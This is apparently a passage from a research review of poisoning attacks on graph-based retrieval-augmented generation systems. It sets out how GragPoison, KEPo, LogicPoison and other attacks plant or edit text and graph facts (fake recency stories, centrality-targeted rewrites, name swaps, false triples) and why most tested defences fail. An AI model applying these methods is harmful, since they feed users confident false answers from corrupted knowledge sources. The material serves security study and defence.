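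Measured in tokens, GragPoison used 32% less text than PoisonedRAG on the geography questions and 16% to 19% less on the other sets. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 68%, but GragPoison used 68% as much text on the geography questions, not 68% less. It saved text because questions shared false relations, each of which affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

Much of the reduction in text disappears if the attacker wants a specific wrong answer to each question, because the supporting relations then have to lead to that answer. This version succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of the questions. It needed more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the four sets and slightly less on the other two.

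### Which parts of the attack matter

Increasing the number of supporting relations from zero to three raised success by 40% to 60%, but increasing it from five to ten added only about 1%. Repeating the same planted text many times also helped very little.

Liang and colleagues then removed other parts of the attack one at a time, in a setting where the attacker knew the graph. The table shows the average loss in percentage points across the four question sets.

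| Removed from the attack | Loss |
|---|---|
| The claim that the false relation is more recent | 18.3 |
| The reason for the change | 11.6 |
| The statement that the old relation no longer holds | 7.0 |
| The choice of a similar entity as the replacement | 5.2 |
| The scattering of planted texts across the documents | 4.2 |

The dates are later than the language model's training data, so nothing the model learned in training can contradict the supposed change. The dates mattered much more on the cybersecurity questions (32.9 points) than on the medical ones (4.9 points). Scattering the texts helps the attacker because the model reads one chunk at a time and may miss a relation in any given chunk.

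The size of the document collection had little effect on the attack. On MuSiQue, the success rate was 92.5% when Liang and colleagues built the graph from a quarter of the documents and 89.2% when they used all of them. The attack also worked on 87.8% of 130 questions that needed three links instead of two.

### Defences against GragPoison

Rewording the question reduced GragPoison's success by at most 2.9 points. "How can I mitigate Stuxnet?" and "What protects against Stuxnet?" lead to the same entities, so the software still retrieves the false relation. Letting the language model use its own knowledge as well as the graph lowered success by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The prompt didn't include an instruction to check the graph against that knowledge, so adding one might lower success further.

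Another test had the system answer each question three times, with some randomness, and used a language model to check whether the reasoning was consistent. This caught roughly 10% of successful attacks on the geography and medical questions but was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. Using perplexity to detect planted passages was no better than guessing when GPT-4o had written them. When Llama had written them, catching 80% meant also flagging 60% of the genuine passages.

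Only trust labels had a large effect. Liang and colleagues gave every text in the MuSiQue collection an extra sentence rating its trustworthiness, with five out of five for genuine texts and three out of five for questionable ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. But a defender would already have to know which sources are questionable, which is the hardest part of the problem.

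### Presenting a false claim as news

The claim of recency was the most useful part of GragPoison's cover story, and the KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) attack consists entirely of such a story. Chen and colleagues also let their attacker ask the target system a question and read the answer, which supplies true facts from the graph to which the attacker can attach a false one.

The planted text is a short history with the false claim at the end. In one example, the system correctly answers that doctors diagnose rectal cancer with MRI, colonoscopy and several other tests. The planted text first states that researchers began exploring PET scans in the early 2000s. It then states that MRI and colonoscopy have been standard practice, but that recent studies found limitations. It ends with an invented 2024 report that recommends PET scans and genetic profiling instead. Because the text mentions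 the true tests, the language model that builds the graph links the false claim to entities that already have many connections.

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has just read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text and |Y| is its length in tokens. If a false claim has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 100. Adding two tokens of history before the claim, each with a probability of 0.1, lowers the perplexity of the whole text to about 3.2 if the history makes the claim almost certain.

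Part of this reduction comes from the greater length. If the two tokens of history were as improbable as the original claim, the result would still fall from 100 to 10. The argument also depends on the history making the false claim nearly certain, so it doesn't show that a real language model would accept the claim.

The experiments provide better evidence. The table shows average success across MuSiQue and two sets of questions about little-known fiction and cancer guidelines. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's answer without contradicting it elsewhere in the response. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks plain RAG by planting one text per question. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system.

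| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

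The four attacks were equally effective against plain RAG, so KEPo's advantage depends on the graph. Global search was harder to attack because a few planted texts have little influence on the summary of a large community. Chen and colleagues ran a simplified version of GraphRAG to save money, and its global search works differently from the original's.

KEPo's lead over GragPoison also depends on the questions. In GraphRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63.2% of the cancer questions and GragPoison on 28.7%, but on MuSiQue the rates were 83.2% and 80.2%. Many of the cancer questions require summarizing several facts, whereas GragPoison targets a single relation on a path. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt GragPoison from its description and allowed it one planted text per question. This may have weakened the attack, which normally spreads several texts through the collection.

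Removing parts of the history made the attack less successful. On the fiction questions, the full text succeeded 63.3% of the time in LightRAG's local search. The rate fell to 45.4% without the passage leading up to the true fact, and to 46.5% without the passage leading from the true fact to the false one. With neither passage, it was 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%. Longer texts worked better up to about 100 words.

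When attacking several questions at once, Chen and colleagues also invented relations between the planted texts so that the texts formed a larger community. This raised average success by only one or two points.

Rewording questions, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering suspicious phrases each lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one point. The last two defences target commands, which KEPo's texts don't contain.

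A story of change should work best for facts that can change, such as medical advice or the behaviour of malware. It would be harder to write one for a fixed fact, such as who directed the film *Heat*.

### A test on building regulations

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) compared two of these approaches on the same LightRAG system and found much lower success rates. The thesis used official UK building guidance and 150 questions, most of them about a specific value such as the minimum width of a stair. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one.

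With five planted passages per question, the method from PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 questions and a version of GragPoison succeeded on 22. The tester had predicted the opposite. But this version of GragPoison left out the claim that the false relation was more recent, which was the part of the cover story that helped most in the original experiments. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a shared relation alone, not against the full attack.

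Retrieval did not limit the PoisonedRAG method, since every answer cited the planted passage even when there was only one per question. With five planted passages, the answers also cited about seven genuine references, so the model had true evidence to weigh against the false. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, the planted passages had crowded out nearly all of the genuine evidence. The attack still did damage when it failed to produce the attacker's value, since about six in ten answers omitted the correct value.

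The thesis tests recency separately, using only three invented notices, each claiming to amend one value in the regulations in 2026. The system repeated the false notice in all 18 answers, although many also gave the correct value.

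## Small edits that break the links in a graph

GragPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, adds text to the document collection. An attacker might instead edit existing text, such as a Wikipedia page. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks of this kind. One rewrites a few passages to control the answer to a chosen question, and the other alters a few dozen words to damage the whole graph.

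### Choosing which passages to rewrite

In the targeted attack, a language model first picks an entity that a given question depends on. The attacker then looks for the part of the graph where changing the facts about that entity would have the most effect. This search uses two measures of an entity's centrality in the graph, degree (the number of connections it has) and betweenness (the share of shortest paths between other entities that pass through it).

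In the film graph of eight facts, *The Godfather*, Coppola and Pacino each have three links. But *The Godfather* is on the shortest path between 13 of the 21 pairs of other entities, compared with 11 for Pacino and 8 for Coppola (a pair counts as half if an equally short path avoids the entity). Removing *The Godfather* would disconnect Pacino, *Heat* and New York from the rest of the graph.

Because GraphRAG draws on community summaries for its answers, the attacker scores each community that contains the target entity:

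V = (1 + D)(1 + B) / log(1 + L)

D and B are the entity's degree and betweenness within the community, and L is the length of the community's summary. Suppose D and B both range from 0 to 1. An entity with D = 0.5 and B = 0.4 scores 0.40 if the summary is 200 words long, while an entity with D = 0.8 and B = 0.6 scores only 0.38 if the summary is 2,000 words long. The attacker therefore picks the community with the shorter summary, where changing the entity affects more of the text.

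Within that community, the attacker considers only the chunks of text behind the target entity, its direct neighbours and the links among them. Each chunk gets a score:

C = 0.5 × structure + 0.3 × relevance + 0.2 × tone

Structure is the PageRank of the chunk's entity, which is high when other highly ranked entities link to it. Relevance is the similarity between the chunk and the question. Tone is a language model's rating of how emotionally charged the chunk is. A chunk with a structure value of 0.9, relevance of 0.4 and tone of 0.1 scores 0.59, ahead of a more relevant chunk with values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, which scores 0.54. GPT-4o then rewrites the three highest-scoring chunks, changing facts or tone but keeping the style.

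Wen and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the finished graph, yet the centrality measures and community summaries come from a finished graph. A real attacker would have to build a surrogate by running similar software on the same documents. The experiments don't test how closely such a surrogate would match the target.

The tests used Microsoft's GraphRAG, with GPT-4o-mini building the graph. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions about each of three texts, and each question required combining information from several sections.

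| Text | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG | Inserting emotional words | Words changed by targeted attack: fewest / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 18.2% | 48 / 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 14.3% | 76 / 325 |
| Wikipedia on Japan's asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 15.8% | 113 / 334 |

With so few questions, each is worth three to five percentage points, so the differences between texts mean little. The lead of about 20 points over PoisonedRAG is more convincing.

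The paper reports that the smallest edit, 48 words, changed under 0.06% of *The Little Prince*, whose length it gives as 94,496 words. The book has only about 17,000 words in English, so that total is probably a character count. If so, the smallest edit changed about 0.3% of the book and the average edit about 0.9%.

Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk succeeded 55.8% of the time. Rewriting two raised this to 81.3% and three to 91.2%, after which more made little difference. Structure was the best single criterion for ranking chunks, with a success rate of 65.3%, compared with 58.2% for relevance and 51.7% for tone. Weighting all three equally gave 89.8%. The attacker gains much more from combining structure with relevance and tone than from tuning the weights.

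### Words that connect sentences

The universal attack doesn't require a target question or a graph. It exploits coreference, the use of different expressions to refer to the same thing. If one sentence introduces Al Pacino and the next begins "He was born in New York", the language model must connect "he" to Pacino to extract his birthplace. An attacker could replace "he" with "the performer". A reader would still understand the sentence, but the model might create a separate entity called "the performer" and attach the birthplace to that.

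For each chunk, a language model finds these references and proposes small rewrites that make them vaguer. The attacker extracts entities and relations from each version and chooses the rewrite with the highest score:

I = 0.25 × change in entities + 0.25 × change in relations + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the original)

The last term in the formula favors rewrites that are less similar to the original, although Wen and colleagues describe it as keeping the meaning close. Only the separate limits on the rewrites, such as a maximum edit distance, keep the changes small.

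The attack changed 32 words of *The Little Prince* and 60 words of the Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War. The paper reports both changes as under 0.05% of the text, but the share for *The Little Prince* is probably about 0.2%. The table shows the accuracy of the answers.

| System | No attack | Synonyms substituted | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| LightRAG | 90% | 85% | 45% |

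All six figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 questions. If so, each system answered nine fewer correctly after the attack.

On the page about the war, only 56% of the entities and 28% of the links in GraphRAG's clean graph reappeared after the attack. In LightRAG the figures were 43% and 14%. But a language model may extract different entities and relations each time it reads the same text, and the paper doesn't report how much the graphs differ without an attack. The explanation also implies that entities will split into several, which should increase their number, but the number fell in all four graphs (two texts on each of two systems). The attack clearly disrupted extraction, but lost or renamed entities may explain more of the damage than split ones.

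Three defences missed nearly all the edits from these attacks. A perplexity filter found 6% of the chunks altered by the targeted attack and 4% of those altered by the universal one. A language model that classified chunks as clean or poisoned found 12% and 10%, but most of the chunks it flagged were clean. The third defence, which compared the meaning of each chunk with that of the original, was tested only on the universal attack and found 6%. A defender who has the original could find every edit by comparing the wording, but on a page that many people edit, this wouldn't show which changes were malicious.

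### Swapping names

*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks GraphRAG by exchanging names throughout the documents. The attacker selects two sets of names. The first contains the 5% of names that occur in the most documents within each of 18 types, such as people, organisations and dates. The attacker uses the number of documents as a proxy for degree, since a name that occurs in many documents will probably have many links. The second set contains the names of entities that the target questions depend on, including those at intermediate steps.

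The attacker makes a separate list of the selected names of each type, then replaces every mention of a name with the entry before it in the list, and the first entry with the last. Each person becomes another person and each date becomes another date, so the sentences still read naturally.

Suppose someone asks, "In which city was the director of *Apocalypse Now* born?" The table shows what three swaps would do if the documents contained only the facts in the film graph.

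| Names swapped | Path from the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | *Apocalypse Now* → Coppola → Detroit | Detroit |
| *Apocalypse Now* and *Heat* | *Apocalypse Now* → no director | dead end |
| Coppola and Pacino | *Apocalypse Now* → Pacino → Detroit | Detroit |
| Detroit and New York | *Apocalypse Now* → Coppola → New York | New York |

The first swap leads to a dead end because the documents now name Coppola as the director of *Heat*. All they say about *Apocalypse Now* is that Pacino stars in it. The second swap doesn't change the answer because the documents now say both that Pacino directed the film and that he was born in Detroit.

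This is a problem for the paper's explanation. In its example, the question is where the director of the film *Gaby: A True Story* was born. The attacker replaces Luis Mandoki, the director, with Quentin Tarantino, and the system answers Knoxville, Tarantino's actual birthplace, instead of Mexico City. But if the attacker replaces every mention of Mandoki, the documents also give Mexico City as Tarantino's birthplace. The path would break only if the attacker missed some mentions, perhaps because they gave only the surname, or if the language model relied on information about Tarantino from its training. The model that selects the names also has instructions to use only the wording of the question, which doesn't mention Mandoki, so he would be on the list only if his name were among the most frequent.

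The attack reliably breaks the match between the names in the documents and the names in the question and the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues instead describe it as damaging the graph's structure. They argue that changing frequent names shifts the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the table of which entities are linked, and so disrupts the flow of information through the graph. But a consistent renaming would only reorder the rows and columns of that table, which leaves every eigenvalue the same. If the graph used identifiers instead of names, it would be identical before and after the renaming.

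The results fit this interpretation. The table shows each attack's average success rate across three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B), with 500 questions per benchmark. GFM-RAG searches its graph with a trained neural network.

| System | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA: LogicPoison | 2WikiMultihopQA: PoisonedRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA: LogicPoison | MuSiQue: PoisonedRAG | MuSiQue: LogicPoison |
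|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.6% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 74.1% | 97.5% |
| GraphRAG | 79.4% | 91.8% | 75.9% | 94.6% | 76.9% | 96.8% |
| GFM-RAG | 51.6% | 79.5% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 59.8% | 94.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 65.7% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 64.3% | 90.6% |

LogicPoison worked about as well on plain RAG, which has no graph to damage, as on GraphRAG. HippoRAG 2 was the most resistant system, and on it LogicPoison beat PoisonedRAG by only three or four points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

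An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the answer didn't match the correct one. This includes mistakes the system would have made anyway, and the paper gives no error rate without an attack. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the weakest attack, which plants copies of the question, can serve as a rough baseline. It succeeded on 18% of questions in GraphRAG, so LogicPoison's 95% reflects real damage. In the same comparison, the rate was 81% for planted instructions and 73% for planted disinformation.

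### Stealth and the size of the edit

LogicPoison adds no text, whereas PoisonedRAG added almost 300,000 tokens for each set of 500 questions. Preparing LogicPoison also took less than a quarter of the time. Rewording the questions lowered its success by at most one point. Perplexity barely distinguished altered texts from clean ones: in a random pair, the altered text would have the higher perplexity about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (The paper names only a tokeniser for this test, a program that splits text into tokens and can't calculate perplexity by itself.)

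Xiao and colleagues also call GragPoison highly detectable because a language model writes its text. But they don't include GragPoison in their comparison, and perplexity had failed to detect GPT-4o's text in GragPoison's own tests.

LogicPoison changes little within each sentence, but it alters many sentences across a collection. The three document collections contain between 41,505 and 73,000 distinct names, and the attack replaces the most frequent 5%, or about 2,000 to 3,700 names, wherever they occur. The paper doesn't report how many words this changes. An attacker who could edit one Wikipedia page could carry out either of the attacks by Wen and colleagues, but would need control of the whole collection for LogicPoison. Anyone who knew the subject would also notice that famous people had exchanged films and birthplaces.

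### Where damage spreads

In LogicPoison, swapping only the frequent names succeeded 92% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA with GraphRAG, compared with 90% for only the names from the questions and 95% for both sets. An attacker could therefore get most of the effect without knowing the questions. But frequent names also occur in more sentences, and the experiments don't include a swap of less frequent names that changes the same amount of text. The result could be due to the number of sentences altered as much as to the names' position in the graph.

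An attacker can also choose targets by how close they are to the entities named in questions. In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park, Le and Cooper (2026) give each entity 1 point for every question that names it, half a point for every question that names an entity one link away, a quarter for two links, and so on up to four links. An entity next to those named in three questions scores 1.5, more than an entity named in only one. The attacker then corrupts what the software has stored about the highest-scoring entities, such as summaries or precomputed rankings. This requires write access to the finished index rather than to the documents.

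In a test on HippoRAG 2, changing 49 of 311,419 stored items made 94% of previously correct answers wrong. Park and colleagues report that each change affected six questions on average in this test, and between 3.4 and 5.8 in three others. But for those three, multiplying the number of changes by the average gives between about 1,400 and 1,900 questions, more than the 1,000 they report sampling, so these averages can't all be right.

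*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests broken links more directly. The attacker first changes words in the question so that the software retrieves the wrong chunks, then deletes triples that connect the main entities of different documents. With LLaMA3-8B, the altered question lowered the average score for answer quality from 30.8 to 14.7, and the deletions lowered it only to 13.9. Most of the relevant evidence may already have been missing before the deletions, so deleting links could do more harm to a system that had retrieved the right chunks. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that the connecting links are the weakest point.

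### What the attacker needs from the text

An attacker can calculate degree, betweenness and PageRank from a graph whose entities have anonymous identifiers, and can often infer the types that LogicPoison also uses. But knowing that e4 is the most central entity doesn't help an attacker who edits documents unless they also know that e4 is *The Godfather* and can find the sentences about it. The universal attack depends even more on wording, since a graph of extracted facts no longer contains the pronouns.

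An attacker who has the documents but not the graph can estimate its structure by counting names or building a surrogate graph. These attacks can therefore work without access to the graph, but they require the text even when the attacker knows the graph's structure.

### A wrong answer or a chosen one

The attacks also give the attacker different amounts of control. The 93.1% for the targeted attack is the share of answers that changed as the attacker intended. The universal attack only makes answers less accurate. LogicPoison counts any failure to give the correct answer as a success, which could include a reply that the information is missing. PoisonedRAG tries to produce a particular false answer, so the comparison with LogicPoison doesn't measure what PoisonedRAG was designed to do.

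An attacker could use a name swap to produce a chosen answer. For example, swapping Detroit and New York predictably changes the answer to the question about the director's birthplace. LogicPoison doesn't use this, because the order of the list decides which name replaces which. To choose the answers, the attacker would have to pick each replacement, and the swap would also affect every other question about either city.

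In the tests on UK building guidance, He uses "disruption" to mean the loss of the correct value, whether or not the attacker's value replaces it. Poisoning lowered the accuracy of the system's answers by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points. An attacker who only wants the system to fail may therefore still leave its users with confident wrong answers.

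## Inserting false facts into a graph that a language model consults

An attacker who poisons documents depends on a language model extracting the false claim when it builds the graph. Zhao and colleagues instead add false triples directly to an existing graph that a KG-RAG system retrieves from. Their attacker knows the graph and the question but not the correct answer or the system's models. The attacker may add only triples made of existing entities and relation types.

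### Completing the path that a question calls for

In the paper's example, someone asks which country was the location for the film *Manchester by the Sea*. The answer is the United States, because the town in the title is in Massachusetts.

The attacker first chooses wrong answers by giving GPT-4 the question and asking for five incorrect entities that sound plausible or confusing, such as the United Kingdom. An answer of the wrong type, such as a person, would achieve little because the system's own language model would probably ignore it. GPT-4 has no list of the graph's entities, so the attacker repeats the request and uses approximate text matching until five names match entities in the graph.

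Next, the attacker predicts which relation paths the system will follow. General-purpose models are poor at this because they lack information about the graph's relation types. The attacker instead uses a version of Llama 2 7B that Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) trained for *Reasoning on Graphs*. The training data paired questions that had known answers with the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in each question and the correct answer. For the question about the film, a suitable path would be (filming location, country).

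The attacker then follows each path to the entity just before its end and attaches the wrong answers there. If "filming location" leads from the film to Manchester, the attacker adds (Manchester, country, United Kingdom), and a system that follows the path finds two countries. (The paper's illustration adds a link from Manchester to England instead, which leads on to the United Kingdom. The method as described always attaches the wrong answer directly.)

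Some predicted paths can't be completed because the graph lacks the necessary links. In that case the attacker picks a random entity as an intermediate node and adds every link on the path. The attacker can add up to four triples for each of the five wrong answers, so the budget is 20 triples per question.

If the path has only one relation, the attacker attaches the wrong answers directly to the entity in the question. For "Who directed *Heat*?", the attacker adds triples such as (Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola).

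### Which steps need names

A relation path contains no entities, so it can serve as a template for false facts in any part of the graph. In the film graph of eight facts, finding where the director of *Apocalypse Now* was born requires the path (directed by, born in). An attacker without entity names could start at e7, follow "directed by" to e6, and add a false "born in" triple there. The attacker could choose e5 as the wrong answer, because another "born in" triple ends at e5, which shows that it is the right kind of entity. The new triple (e6, born in, e5) gives Coppola New York as a second birthplace.

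The attacker still needs some names. Someone has to connect the words "Apocalypse Now" in the question to e7, and the model that predicts paths needs the names of the relation types. Zhao and colleagues' attacker also needs entity names to match GPT-4's wrong answers to the graph. Choosing wrong answers by structure, as with e5, would avoid that step, but the experiments don't test how well this works.

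An attacker who doesn't know the correct answer but can follow a path to its second-to-last entity can take one more step and read the graph's answer. For the director's birthplace, that step leads from e6 to e3. The published attack doesn't use this information and relies on GPT-4 to avoid the correct answer. If GPT-4 can't identify it, one of the five "wrong" answers could be right.

### Four systems and two sets of questions

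Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on all 1,628 test questions in WebQSP and all 3,531 in Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). About two-thirds of the WebQSP questions require only one link to answer, while a fifth of those in CWQ require three or more. Both sets draw on Freebase, and each question comes with a subgraph of about 4,200 triples, which contains everything within a certain distance of the entity in the question. The attacker adds the false triples to this subgraph.

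The four systems retrieve facts in different ways:

- RoG, the system from *Reasoning on Graphs*, predicts relation paths from the question, retrieves every path in the graph that matches them, and gives them all to a language model.
- GCR has a small language model generate paths that exist in the graph, each with a candidate answer. GPT-3.5 then writes the final answer.
- SubgraphRAG scores each triple by its wording and its distance from the entity in the question, and passes the best ones to GPT-3.5.
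- G-retriever looks for entities and relations whose wording resembles the question. It connects them into a subgraph and turns that into a vector for the language model.

A system can give several answers to one question. F1 combines precision, the share of the given answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the system gives. Hit counts a question as answered if at least one correct answer is in the list. Exact match requires the whole list to be right. All figures are percentages. The random additions are 20 facts about the question's entity, each with its other entity replaced at random.

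| Questions | System | F1: no attack | F1: random additions | F1: attack | Hit: no attack | Hit: attack | Exact match: no attack | Exact match: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 85.87 | 75.61 | 45.76 | 8.85 |
| WebQSP | GCR | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 89.80 | 85.75 | 44.29 | 34.52 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 80.28 | 75.98 | 51.29 | 27.52 |
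| WebQSP | G-retriever | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 72.36 | 67.38 | 31.88 | 25.86 |
| CWQ | RoG | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 | 64.94 | 47.95 | 47.18 | 26.71 |
| CWQ | GCR | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 | 62.50 | 57.46 | 36.82 | 31.44 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 | 56.61 | 50.86 | 41.57 | 32.91 |

G-retriever would have needed over 100 hours to process CWQ. RoG had by far the largest loss, 46% of its F1 on WebQSP, compared with 10% for GCR. One passage in the paper lists SubgraphRAG's relative losses in exact match as 65% and 34%, but the scores in the table give 46% and 21%.

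Random additions did little damage except to RoG on CWQ, where they lowered Hit to 56.36%, a drop half as large as the one the real attack caused.

### Wrong answers beside right ones

Although RoG's F1 on WebQSP almost halved, the system still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the questions, down from 86%. Its precision fell from 74.00% to 34.16%, but recall fell only from 76.06% to 63.86%. Much of the loss in F1 therefore comes from wrong answers given alongside correct ones.

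In one of the paper's examples, the question is, in effect, which languages people speak in the country where Michelle Bachelet held government office. The benchmark lists five correct answers, including Spanish and Mapudungun. Before the attack, RoG followed the path from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish and answered "Spanish". The attack added paths to Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch, and RoG then answered "Italian, German, French, Spanish".

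| Measure for this question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1/4 |
| Recall | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| First answer correct | yes | no |

Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a list that contains no correct answer, which the Hit metric measures directly. By that measure, the attack caused RoG to fail on an additional 10% of WebQSP questions and 17% of CWQ questions. For the other three systems, the failure rate rose by 4 to 6 percentage points.

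Someone who reads only the first answer is worse off. With RoG, one of the attacker's answers came first for 43% of the questions on each set, compared with 14% to 29% for the other systems. The share of questions that RoG's first answer got right fell by 31 percentage points on WebQSP but by only 17 on CWQ, so on CWQ the attacker's answer probably often replaced one that was already wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the systems gave any of the attacker's five answers without an attack. Some would probably have appeared anyway, since GPT-4 picked them because they were easy to confuse with the correct answers.

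An attacker who can only add facts has to leave the true one in place. Deleting the true fact has a different drawback, because the system then more often gives no answer than a wrong one. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deletion on a system that turns questions into database queries, removing up to seven triples that contained the correct answer to a question. With the graph DBpedia, the system then gave a different answer to 33.3% of 208 questions, and with Wikidata to 11.4%. Counting cases where it gave no answer raises these figures to about 70% and 60%. Wrong answers were most common for complex questions, including those about the longest or largest of something, perhaps because the query returns the second longest or largest once the true answer is gone.

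### From retrieval to the answer

For RoG and SubgraphRAG, Zhao and colleagues checked separately whether the false facts were retrieved and whether the language model used them. The retriever selected at least one of the added triples for over 90% of the questions. The language model used them less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave one of the attacker's answers in only about half of the cases where its retriever had found one. When the output did include the attacker's answers, they usually made up a large part of the answer list.

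More triples made little difference beyond four for each wrong answer.

The next experiment kept RoG's retrieval the same and changed the language model that writes the answer. The table gives the results on WebQSP as percentages.

| Language model | F1: no attack | F1: attack | Relative loss | Exact match: no attack | Exact match: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.00 | 22.78 | 44 | 7.49 | 0.25 |
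| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.20 | 32.02 | 41 | 26.78 | 5.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.51 | 36.19 | 36 | 31.02 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 39 | 41.34 | 8.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 43 | 41.94 | 11.81 |
| RoG's own model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 46 | 45.76 | 8.85 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with a better command of knowledge graphs are also more sensitive to poisoning. The evidence for this is thin, because the relative losses were similar, the weakest model lost almost as much as RoG's own model, and RoG's model still had the highest F1 after the attack. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is little guide to how a current model would handle the same false facts.

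The table also shows that RoG lost 36% of its F1 even with GPT-3.5, the model that GCR uses, while GCR lost only 10%. This casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that GCR held up so well partly because a general-purpose model makes the final choice.

Retrieval is a more likely cause. RoG passes on every path that matches its predictions, so a path completed by a false triple is included regardless of how many true paths also match. GCR passes on only the paths that its small model generates. The attacker also predicts paths with RoG's own model and prompt, so its predictions should largely match RoG's. Although the attack is labeled black-box, the attacker therefore has a copy of the part of RoG that determines what to retrieve. An attacker with a different path predictor might do less damage to RoG, but the experiments don't test this.

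### How far the results carry over

The 20 false triples were about one in 210 in the experiments, but they would be about one in six million in the whole of Freebase, which contains 126 million triples according to Luo and colleagues. This difference may matter little for a system like RoG, because the subgraphs contain everything near the question's entity and the attack adds triples along paths that start there. Extracting the subgraph after the attack would probably have included most of the false triples. Using a small subgraph could help the attacker more against a system that searches for similar wording, because a search of the full graph would have many more other triples to choose from.

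The experiments also don't measure side effects, because they use a separate subgraph for every question. In a shared graph, placing Manchester in the United Kingdom would affect every other question about the town. The experiments don't test whether the graph's owner would notice that an entity with one country suddenly had six.

The benchmarks are unreliable too. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49.3% of the CWQ answers to be correct. WebQSP still lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Tests of an attack may therefore count some true answers as wrong and some false ones as right. The comparison before and after the attack uses the same questions, so a large drop like RoG's is still meaningful, but differences of a few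 points between systems are less certain.

Zhao and colleagues also don't separate the effect of a plausible wrong answer from the effect of a completed path, because their random additions have neither. Later work by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *GRACE*, suggests that the path matters a great deal. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-35B multiple-choice questions along with a small graph that contained the answer. In one test, they added facts with the right type of answer but the wrong relation. For a question about France's currency, for example, they kept the link from France to the euro and added the French franc as a former currency. These additions lowered accuracy only from 62.76% to 62.14%. In another test, they replaced the true answer on the path with a false one, and the model chose the false answer 42% of the time. They didn't test a false answer alongside the true one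 on the same path, which is what Zhao and colleagues' attack creates.

The placement of false facts also affects retrieval. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tested the effect of adding plausible errors to graphs, either within two links of the entities in the question or across the whole graph. Most systems generally deteriorated more slowly when the errors were spread out, because fewer of them lay on the paths to an answer.

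### Graphs passed to the model as vectors

G-retriever lost only 12% of its F1 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They suggest that the attacker has less control when the language model receives the graph as a vector instead of as text alone. In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that such vectors can protect a system, but that an attacker who knows the system well can use them to attack it.

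Lyu and colleagues studied G-retriever and a similar system called GNP. Both systems use a graph neural network to condense the retrieved part of the graph into a vector, and they put this vector before the text, which also includes the retrieved facts. As a first test, Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to the description of Cornell University meant to make the language model refuse to answer. When asked 10 questions about the university, three systems that use only text, including RoG, refused, while G-retriever and GNP answered as usual.

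G-retriever also refused when the vector contained only zeros or random numbers, so the protection depends on what the vector encodes. Lyu and colleagues call this "semantic anchoring", meaning that the vector summarises the facts around the entity and keeps the model's internal state close to the question. However, the test is weak because G-retriever couldn't answer the example question without a meaningful vector, even from clean text, so the test compares a working system with one that had already failed.

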